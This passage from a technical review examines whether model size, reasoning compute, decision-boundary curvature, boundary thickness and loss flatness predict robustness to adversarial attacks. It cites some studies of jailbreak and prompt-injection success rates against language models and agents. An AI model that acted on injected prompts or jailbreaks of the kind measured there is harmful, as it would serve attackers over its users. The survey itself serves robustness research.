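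| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Swaps for plausible words | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to every kind of edit and took the most edits to fool. Inserted sentences rarely worked, but they worked more often against larger models. Kendall's τ between size and attack success is −0.33 for simple edits and plausible words, 0.33 for gradient-guided swaps and 1 for inserted sentences, so the direction of the relationship depends on the attack.

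Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size, since the largest is built on Llama 3.1 and the other two on Llama 3.2, a later release. The result still counts against using size as a predictor, because someone choosing among these models by parameter count would have passed over the most robust one.

### A theoretical argument for size

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness provably grows with capacity in in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their theorem concerns a simplified network with one layer of linear attention, attention being the operation that combines information from different tokens. The network sees N examples of a linear relationship between numbers and predicts the next value. The adversary doesn't edit any text, but shifts the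 distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The bound is

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where d is the number of input dimensions, m is the width of each attention unit, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on m. When the term with m dominates, the shift that the network can safely tolerate grows with √m, so a network four times as wide tolerates twice the shift.

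This growth has a limit because the term with C₂ doesn't shrink as m grows. The paper's √m rule leaves out that limit. Zhang and colleagues set C₂ to ½. With 16 examples and an allowed increase in error of 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing beyond ρ = 2, however wide the network is.

The proof also has a gap because it treats the trained network as equivalent to ridge regression, whose predictions do not depend on m, and then introduces the factor √(d/m) by assuming how sensitivity scales with width. Simulations gave a growth rate of m^0.453, close to the predicted m^0.5, but they too used artificial regression tasks.

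Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed above 70% accuracy. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But with four examples, it was lower for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.57) than for the 3-billion-parameter model (0.60). Zhang and colleagues call raw parameter count a noisy predictor.

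These shares probably don't measure robust learning from examples. Once more than half of the labels are wrong, a model that follows the examples should learn the wrong rule, so one that still answers correctly must be relying on its earlier training. The scores above 0.5 also fall outside the paper's stated range for the test, 0 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and leave open whether the theorem extends to the softmax attention in ordinary language models. The evidence doesn't cover jailbreaks or prompt injections.

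### Comparisons within and across families

Other recent comparisons suggest that size predicts robustness better within a model family than between families. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested search models from the Qwen3 family. On one dataset, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% at 8 billion. On another, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one.

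*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from different families. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, which would suggest that larger models are substantially harder to attack, but with so few models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Jailbreaks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 18.4% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 62.0% against a 7-billion-parameter model from the Mistral family. The 44-point gap between the Mistral model and the Llama model of similar size is much larger than the 12-point gap between the two Llama models.

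A larger model can do worse than a smaller one. *RIPA* (2026) tested prompt injections against language models that control robots. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed in every run, while an older Llama model with 8 billion resisted one type of injection in all 100 runs. The study shows that size alone doesn't make a model robust, but it can't separate the effects of size and training because it tested only one model per size class.

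Developers often don't publish parameter counts for their most capable models, so some studies use general capability instead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports attack success rates from a public prompt-injection competition of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, listed from most to least capable. Across all the models tested, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 and not significant. *AgentPerturb* (2026) also found a weak relationship among ten models. Two DeepSeek models were one point apart on a capability index, but on one benchmark, disturbances in their working environment lowered one model's score more than ten times as much as the other's.

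### Spending more compute on each answer

Many language models can reason in writing before they answer, and longer reasoning uses more compute at inference, when the model is in use, without adding parameters. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), QwQ-32B's robustness to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75% as its reasoning allowance grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them away from the best purchase. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Parameter count is the same at each setting, so a robustness prediction for such a model also has to specify how much reasoning it will do.

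More reasoning does not help against every attack. QwQ-32B's extra tokens helped little against harmful requests, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found only a marginal improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for OpenAI's o3-mini. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found large gains against prompt injections in web pages. But when the same team gave a reasoning model images that an attacker had altered, more reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

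McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference compute helps most when a model is already somewhat robust. They used PGD to alter images so that models would give a wrong answer, and added a written instruction to the prompt that contradicted this answer. Repeating the instruction five times raised the average number of PGD steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for a heavily adversarially trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for an ordinary one.

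They also tested whether step-by-step reasoning would help large models that had no adversarial training. On altered images, it raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 13.0% to 18.0% and that of a 90-billion-parameter model from 27.0% to 27.5%. Neither gain was significant at their 1% threshold, although the 72-billion-parameter model's came close (p = 0.013). A smaller model with an adversarially trained image encoder improved from 56.0% to 65.5%, but on an easier version of the test with fewer possible answers.

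## Does a less curved decision boundary make a model more robust?

Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to have flatter decision boundaries than ordinarily trained ones, but a flat boundary does not make a classifier robust, and ranking robust models by curvature often puts them in the wrong order. Unlike parameter count, curvature depends on training, so it could in principle reflect the large effect of adversarial training. But robustness depends on how far the boundary is from the image, which curvature does not measure.

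### Curvature of the boundary and curvature of the loss

Let F(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one other class. The boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where F(x) = 0.

In two dimensions, the boundary is a line or a curve. Its curvature at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it most closely there, and a straight line has a curvature of zero. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, the boundary is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. It can bend by different amounts in different directions, and like a saddle, it can curve up in one direction and down in another. The principal curvatures are its curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of highest and lowest curvature. The mean curvature is their average, so a surface that bends sharply can still have a mean curvature of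 zero, for example if its principal curvatures are 10 and −10.

The sign of curvature depends on a convention. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) count curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image, as a sphere centred on it would, and negative where it bends away.

Input-space loss curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along its eigenvectors. Papers often use "curvature" for both this property and the curvature of the decision boundary. Weight-space flatness concerns changes to the weights instead of the input.

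Boundary curvature and loss curvature can differ greatly, even in a linear classifier. With two classes and F(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is perfectly flat. But the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to x is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. This peaks at ‖w‖²/4 on the boundary. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the peak by 10,000, and dividing them by 100 makes the loss almost flat, but neither moves the boundary. Loss curvature can therefore change when robustness doesn't, which is a flaw in a proxy. Boundary curvature doesn't have this flaw because it depends only on where F is zero.

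### A flat boundary can be very close

The distance from an input x to a linear classifier's boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Take w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and b = −6.95. Then w·x + b is 0.05 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the boundary is only 0.01 away. Changing b can move the boundary as close to x as one likes while keeping it flat.

Suppose another classifier's boundary is a sphere of radius 1 centred on the input. All its principal curvatures are 1, but an attacker has to move a distance of 1 to reach it, 100 times as far as to the flat boundary. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attacker always succeeds against the flat boundary and never against the sphere. Ranking the two classifiers by curvature would therefore rate the less robust one as more robust.

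### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Low curvature has one proven consequence for how robustness to random noise relates to robustness to deliberate attacks. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest perturbation that changes a label with the amount of random noise needed to change it.

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an input, an attacker needs a perturbation of length r to cross it. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the length of random noise typically points towards the boundary, so the noise has to be about √d times as long as the attacker's perturbation. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Crossing a boundary 0.01 away therefore takes noise of length about 0.55, and crossing one at distance 1 takes about 55. The ratio of noise to adversarial perturbation is the same in both cases, although the second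 classifier is 100 times as robust as the first.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that this ratio also holds approximately for curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point without crossing it, on the side where that ball is smaller. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius of these balls along the whole boundary between two classes.

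The condition on this curvature is strict. For noise in a single random direction, the curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary must be at most 0.2/d, and a further constant lowers this limit. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the radius of curvature must be at least 15,360 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

The theorem also covers an attacker who chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The ratio is then √(d/m), so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images per network from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In subspaces as small as 1% of the input dimensions, the average ratio was within 10% of the predicted value.

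The researchers took this agreement as a sign that the boundaries had little curvature. Two-dimensional cross-sections also looked nearly flat, except at the corners where boundaries with different classes meet. The researchers did not estimate the curvature directly, which is difficult in high dimensions. But attackers could fool these standard networks with tiny perturbations, so if the boundaries were as flat as the evidence suggests, flatness did not make the networks robust.

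### How loss curvature can shorten the distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, make a more direct case for low curvature, using the curvature of the loss. They approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function:

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r + ½ r·Hr

Here r is the perturbation, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. To change the label, the attacker must raise the loss by c. With two classes, the label changes once the loss reaches log 2 (about 0.69), so c is log 2 minus the current loss.

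Suppose that the loss curves most strongly in the direction of the gradient, and call that curvature ν. An attacker who moves a distance s in this direction raises the loss by ‖g‖s + ½νs². Setting this equal to c and solving for s gives the distance to the boundary:

s = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

If the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature differ, the same formula gives a lower bound on the distance. Replacing ‖g‖ with the part of the gradient that lies along the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound. The following distances are for c = 0.5 and the two directions aligned:

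| Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

At a fixed slope, more curvature brings the boundary closer to the input. But the last model has no curvature and is the least robust, because its loss is ten times as steep. Low curvature is therefore an advantage only when the models being compared have about the same slope and starting loss.

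Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the two directions align in a CIFAR-10 network by computing the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and would be about 0.02 for two random ones. It averaged 0.43 before they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterward. Within the quadratic approximation, the bounds are therefore fairly tight for the fine-tuned network and looser for the original.

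The fine-tuning also greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, measured at 100 test images. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate against a single gradient step but only 0.2% accurate against 20 PGD steps. After fine-tuning, its accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%. Further steps add little when the loss is nearly linear around an image, because the first gradient already points in the right direction.

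### Training a network to have low loss curvature

Adversarial training might reduce curvature as a side effect while making networks robust in some other way. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), adds this term to the loss during training:

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

The direction z comes from the signs of the gradient, and h is the length of a short step. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over this step, as it does where the loss is strongly curved. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes per image and does not involve training on adversarial examples.

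They fine-tuned two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked them with 20 PGD steps at 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet-28-10, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet-28-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

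Stronger versions of the attack made little difference. With 40 or 100 PGD steps, the WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them directly, reduced accuracy to 44.5%. With gradient masking, SPSA would probably have lowered accuracy more than PGD did, so these results are evidence against masking. All of these tests predate AutoAttack, which has lowered the reported robustness of many other defences.

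CURE is good evidence that penalising loss curvature can make a network more robust. It doesn't establish that the lower curvature was responsible, because the penalty may also make the loss less steep. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022), a network trained with CURE on CIFAR-100 had an average gradient norm of 8.86, compared with 19.66 for an ordinary network.

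### Separating curvature from slope

Srinivas and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with normalized curvature, the size of the Hessian of the loss divided by the size of its gradient. Doubling the loss doubles both, so the ratio stays the same.

Rescaling the logits still changes normalized curvature. For the linear classifier above, it equals p‖w‖, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes w 100 times as large and doesn't lower p for any correctly classified image, so normalized curvature rises at least a hundredfold for those images, although every adversarial example stays the same.

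They also derived a bound that combines slope and curvature. If the loss is approximately quadratic, a perturbation of length r changes it by at most

r · ‖g‖ · (1 + ½ r · C)

where C is the normalized curvature. The slope multiplies the whole expression, whereas curvature matters only in proportion to the length of the perturbation. A model can have a small C and still allow a large change in the loss if its gradient is steep.

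To obtain networks with low curvature, Srinivas and colleagues replaced ReLU, the usual activation function, with a smoother function whose curvature is adjustable during training. They also limited how much each layer can amplify its input, because amplification in one layer increases the effect of curvature in others. They compared this with six other ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The attack was PGD with a limit of 0.1 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the figures are averages over two runs:

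| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
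| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Reducing normalized curvature from 271 to 70 raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 points. The low-curvature network and the adversarially trained one have almost the same curvature, but their accuracies under attack differ by 25 points. Gradient norm separates the models much better. All four models with a norm below 10 have accuracies under attack above 61%, and all three with a norm above 18 are below 40%.

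Curvature seems to matter once the slope is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty reduced normalized curvature from 89 to 25 and raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points. At a perturbation limit of 0.2, the gain was 4.6 points, from 38.1% to 42.7%. The larger gain fits the bound, in which curvature has more influence on longer perturbations.

Combining the two properties also ranks these seven models by accuracy under attack better than using either alone. Ranking models with lower values as more robust gives a Kendall's τ of 0.43 for normalized curvature and 0.57 for the gradient norm. Ranking them by the bound, computed from each model's average slope and curvature, gives 0.71. The models share an architecture and a dataset, so this result doesn't show how well the bound would rank more varied models.

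The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee here. If the loss is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the model must predict it. But even for the model with the lowest value, the bound allows a perturbation of length 0.1 to raise the loss by about 2.2.

Slope and raw loss curvature can also give very different impressions of the same model depending on whether they are measured on training or test images. Srinivas and colleagues report that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. Normalized curvature differed far less, by about 3% for the ordinary network.

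### Estimating boundary curvature with a black-box attack

The experiments with CURE and low-curvature networks concern the curvature of the loss. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated the curvature of the boundary itself, using only the labels a model returns.

Sun's method runs inside an existing attack, which starts from a point on the boundary and searches a two-dimensional slice of the input space for boundary points closer to the image. Once the attack has found two boundary points, Sun assumes that the boundary between them is an arc of a circle. He then searches for the point on this arc closest to the image, and the three points determine the circle and its curvature. The result is the boundary's curvature in one slice, not its mean curvature or its full set of principal curvatures.

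Sun applied this to models from RobustBench, using 100 pairs of images for each dataset. For every pair, the attack looked for the boundary between the class of the first image and that of the second. He grouped the estimates by distance from the image and reported the average logarithm of the curvature. These are the results for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and four robust ones:

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Log curvature at distance 1–2 | Log curvature at distance 3–4 |
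|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary training) | −0.63 | 1.17 |
| 54.92% | −1.90 | −1.10 |
| 57.14% | −1.64 | −1.59 |
| 59.64% | −1.70 | −1.64 |
| 67.73% | −3.03 | −2.10 |

The ordinary model's decision boundary is clearly the most curved. The logarithms are presumably natural, since Sun discarded estimates above 1,000 and some of his averages exceed 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000. If so, the ordinary model's boundary is roughly 3 to 11 times as curved as those of the robust models in the nearer range. The gap was larger on ImageNet.

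Sun's data only partly support his conclusion that, among the robust models, lower curvature also goes with greater robustness, especially at small distances. At distances of 1 to 2, the least robust of the four robust models is the second flattest, and Kendall's τ between flatness and robust accuracy is 0.33. Including the ordinary model raises τ to 0.6, which shows how much of the apparent relationship comes from the difference between ordinary and robust models.

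At distances of 3 to 4, ranking the models from least to most curved matches their ranking from most to least robust exactly. These distances are less relevant to the test, however, because a CIFAR-10 perturbation within 8/255 on every pixel value has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. Among the models trained against Euclidean perturbations, one with 83.68% robust accuracy had a more curved boundary at every distance than one with 78.80%.

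The measurements are also quite sensitive to Sun's method. To choose a slice, the method estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With 10 to 40 queries, this estimate was typically off by about 40 degrees within the slice. In that experiment, the average log curvature of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at distances of 1 to 2 was between 1.49 and 1.79, compared with −0.63 in his main results for the same distances. This difference of more than 2 is larger than most differences between the ordinary and robust models.

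Curvature also depends on which boundary the attack looks for. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, usually finds a closer boundary than a targeted attack, which needs a particular one. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, Sun found that the untargeted boundary had a log curvature of −1.77 at distances of 1 to 2, compared with −0.63 for the targeted boundary. The untargeted figure was also slightly lower than the corresponding figures for two of the robust models. Despite the lower curvature, most attacks make faster progress when they are untargeted. Sun points out that curvature is not a direct indicator of how easily an attack succeeds.

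### Measuring curvature in all directions

Paiton and colleagues computed all the principal curvatures from the derivatives of the logits. This took far more computation, so their sample is small. They studied ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, with one training run for each of the four networks. They measured distances to the boundary on 100 test images. For the ResNet-50 they measured curvature on 50 images with ten boundary points each, but for the WideResNet they used only 10 images.

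To find these boundary points, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on, for up to 50 directions. The boundary was close in many directions. Perturbations of length 0.25 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9% in the nearest direction and to 10.5% in the tenth. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 79.9% accuracy in its nearest direction and its full clean accuracy of 90.8% in the tenth.

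This counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from narrow spikes in the boundary. In the ordinary networks, the boundary tended to bulge towards the image near these points. Both networks had positive and negative principal curvatures at every point Paiton and colleagues examined, so a mean curvature near zero doesn't imply a flat surface.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. The difference was largest in the directions where the boundary came closest to the image and smaller in random directions. Measuring along random directions could therefore miss much of the difference between a robust network and a fragile one.

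Training method affected the decision boundary's curvature and distance from the images much more than architecture or clean accuracy did. This supports using curvature to distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but it seems less useful for comparing adversarially trained networks with each other. The adversarially trained WideResNet was more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its boundary was farther from the images, but their curvature profiles were largely similar. This comparison used only 10 images.

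The relationship also failed across datasets. In the directions the search had found, the adversarially trained MNIST network had a more curved boundary than the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but its boundary was much farther from the inputs. Under perturbations of length 2, the MNIST network was 69.0% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network 2.7%. Handwritten digits are easier to tell apart than photographs, but a general predictor would have to work despite such differences.

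### Errors in earlier curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues also compared the formulas that earlier papers used for "boundary curvature" and found that they do not all measure the same thing. CURE uses the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. Another paper uses the Hessian of the logit difference F without dividing by the length of F's gradient, so multiplying the logits by 100 would multiply the measured curvature by 100 without moving the boundary.

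They tested their own formula and two others on spheres, whose curvature is known. Every principal curvature of a sphere of radius 10 is 0.1. In ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was wrong by about 150,000 on average, one from Poole and colleagues (2016) was wrong by 0.01, and their own was exact up to rounding.

The error in Poole and colleagues' formula is less serious than this comparison suggests. In every test, the error equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, as it would if the formula gave every principal curvature correctly but included an extra zero in the average, for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the average would be off by only 0.03%. The thesis formula has a more serious problem because it omits the step that scales the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues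 acknowledge that the values computed in the earlier papers may be correct for the cases studied there.

### Finding the boundary already requires an attack

Both ways of measuring boundary curvature involve attacking the model. Sun estimates it by running 20 to 60 rounds of a black-box attack on each pair of images, and Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest perturbation, which is itself an attack.

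Measuring the boundary's curvature near an image requires finding the nearest boundary point, which largely defeats the purpose of a proxy. The distance from the image to that point is the size of the perturbation the attacker needs, so there is little reason to use the curvature instead. If the search misses the nearest point, for instance because of gradient masking, the measured distance will be too large and the curvature will describe the wrong part of the boundary. Loss curvature is much easier to compute, since CURE's version needs only two gradients per image, but rescaling the logits changes it.

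### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues proposed a different geometric measure in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020). Boundary thickness is the distance over which a model's output passes from one class to another between two inputs. Let x₁ be an image of class i, let x₂ be an input that the model assigns to class j, and let g be the probability of class i minus that of class j. The thickness along the line between them is

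‖x₁ − x₂‖ · ∫₀¹ 1[α < g(x(t)) < β] dt

where x(t) = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂ runs from x₂ to x₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 where g is between the thresholds α and β, and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the share of the line on which the model is in transition, and multiplying by the length of the line turns it into a distance. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives the model's thickness. In practice, x₂ is usually an adversarial example made from x₁, so this measure requires an attack as well.

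Suppose that α = 0 and β = 0.75, and that a linear classifier's logit difference grows by 2 for each unit of distance from the boundary. The probabilities differ by 0.75 at a distance of 0.97, where the logits differ by 1.95. For an image at distance 1, whose adversarial example lies just across the boundary, the thickness is therefore 0.97. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the thickness to 0.0097 but leaves the image at distance 1 from the boundary, so thickness also fails the rescaling check.

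Yang and colleagues found that thin boundaries went with lower robustness and a larger robust generalization gap. Several common forms of regularization and data augmentation made boundaries thicker, including mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. They showed mathematically that mixup is closely related to maximising thickness. Adding noise to mixup thickened the boundary further and made networks more robust to both attacks and ordinary image corruptions.

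These results mainly support using thickness as a training target. Kim and colleagues later tested it as a predictor on their collection of more than 1,300 networks.

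## Why were flat loss surfaces expected to signal robustness?

Researchers expected flat loss surfaces to signal robustness because networks with flatter surfaces often did better on new data, and because a small change to the input of a linear model has the same effect as a small change to its weights. Flattening the loss surface during adversarial training does make networks more robust. But flatness is much less reliable as a predictor of robustness, and some measures of it differ between networks that compute exactly the same function.

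### Ways to measure flatness

Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the network's weights where the loss is lower than at nearby settings. A minimum is flat if small weight changes raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. One measure of flatness is the average increase in loss over random weight changes of a fixed size. Another uses the change of that size that raises the loss most, which is found by a search much like PGD's search for a damaging change to an image.

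For small changes, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights gives both answers. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a weight change of length ρ raises the loss by about

average increase = ½ρ² × (trace of the Hessian / number of weights)

worst-case increase = ½ρ² × (largest eigenvalue of the Hessian)

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Here are two invented networks with four weights each, for ρ = 0.1:

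| Eigenvalues | Average increase | Worst-case increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The network in the top row is flatter on average and sharper in the worst case, so "the flatter network" can mean either one.

### Changing the input or changing the weights

Interest in flatness began with ordinary generalization. The loss surface for test images differs slightly from the one for training images, so their lowest points are usually in different places. At a flat minimum, this mismatch raises the test loss only slightly. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of ordinary generalization and found that sharpness measures performed best.

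The linear classifier used earlier, F(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −6.95, illustrates the link to adversarial examples. At x = (1, 1), F is 0.05. An attacker who changes the input by δ = (−0.006, −0.008) lowers F to 0, which puts the input on the boundary. Changing the weights by v = (−0.025, −0.025) instead lowers F by the same amount.

Such a v exists for every δ:

v = (w·δ / ‖x‖²) x

The length of v is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, so v is never larger relative to the weights than δ is relative to the input. In the example, both ratios are 0.7%. If no weight change of up to 0.7% raises the loss on an image by much, no input change of up to 0.7% can do so either.

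This also works for the first layer of a fully connected network, because the later layers receive the same values either way. It generally fails in a convolutional network, because each layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image and can't reproduce the effect of an arbitrary change to the pixels. In addition, flatness measures usually apply the same weight change to many images and average the loss over them, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image.

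### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, studied the flatness of the loss surface during adversarial training. They plotted the robust loss (the average loss on adversarial examples) as they moved the weights in random directions. Their ResNet-18 ended training on CIFAR-10 with a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. The surface was flat while the gap between training and test robust accuracy was small, and it grew sharper as the gap widened.

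They then designed a training method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), to keep the surface flat. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of training images to make adversarial examples.
2. Move the weights in the direction that raises the average loss on these examples, changing each layer by at most a small fraction of its size (0.5% in the main tests).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
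4. Return to the original weights and use this gradient for an ordinary training step.

The network therefore learns weights whose neighbours also have a low robust loss. AWP adds about 8% to the training time. These are the results for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
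| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training, then adversarial training | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% |

The table uses the best point in each training run. AWP's benefit can be much larger at the end of training. It raised the ResNet-18's final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%, mostly by preventing robust overfitting, which normally sets in late in adversarial training. During robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images.

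### How closely flatness tracks robustness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with numbers. Their average-case score is

average robust loss after random weight changes − robust loss at the original weights

Both scores measure how much the loss changes when the weights move, and a low score means a flat surface. The first uses ten random weight changes, each altering a layer by up to half its size, with PGD run again after every change. The worst-case score uses the most damaging weight change found, limited to 0.075% of each layer's size. Because both scores involve attacked images, they are easy to mistake for measures of how flat the loss is around an image.

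Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the adversarial training method (including AWP, TRADES and MART), activation function, learning-rate schedule and regularization. Across these models, the correlation with robust loss was 0.85 for the average-case score (0.87 for ranks) and 0.54 for the worst-case score. The average-case correlation dropped to 0.27 when they measured flatness on the clean loss, without attacking the images.

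So the strong correlation depends on attacking the model. The average-case score takes 400 gradient steps per image. Half of these are 20 PGD steps for each of ten weight changes, and the other half are ten restarts of 20 steps at the original weights. That second half is enough to measure the robust loss directly, which is one of the two terms in the score.

Robust loss also differs from robust accuracy because it depends on how confident the model is. Stutz and colleagues found that above a loss of about 2.3, the level given by random guessing among ten classes, lowering the robust loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, cut the average-case score from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised robust accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.8%.

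Their main table lists 19 models with their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ranking flatter models as more robust gives a Kendall's τ of 0.49 for the average-case score and 0.52 for the worst-case score. The average-case score perfectly separates the ten most robust models, which all score 0.57 or less, from the other nine, which all score 0.65 or more. But it is almost useless for ranking models within each group, with a τ of 0.07 among the ten and −0.28 among the nine.

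Early stopping, which means using the network saved when its robust accuracy on held-out images was highest, explains part of this pattern. The standard adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.4% with early stopping and 37.2% after all 150 epochs, and its loss surface became sharper as its robustness declined. Stutz and colleagues conclude that early stopping works by finding a flatter minimum.

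However, most of the models Stutz and colleagues compared had trained to the end and had overfitted to different degrees. When they sorted the 19 models into three groups by final robustness, the best group averaged 6.7 points higher than the worst. With early stopping, the difference was only 0.8 points, and the worst group was more robust than the middle one. Flatness may therefore have reflected how much each model had overfitted more than how robust its training method could make it. Early-stopped models from RobustBench do support a link between flatness and robustness, since they were both flatter and more robust than the models Stutz and colleagues had trained, though most of them also had wider architectures.

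### Sharpness-aware minimization

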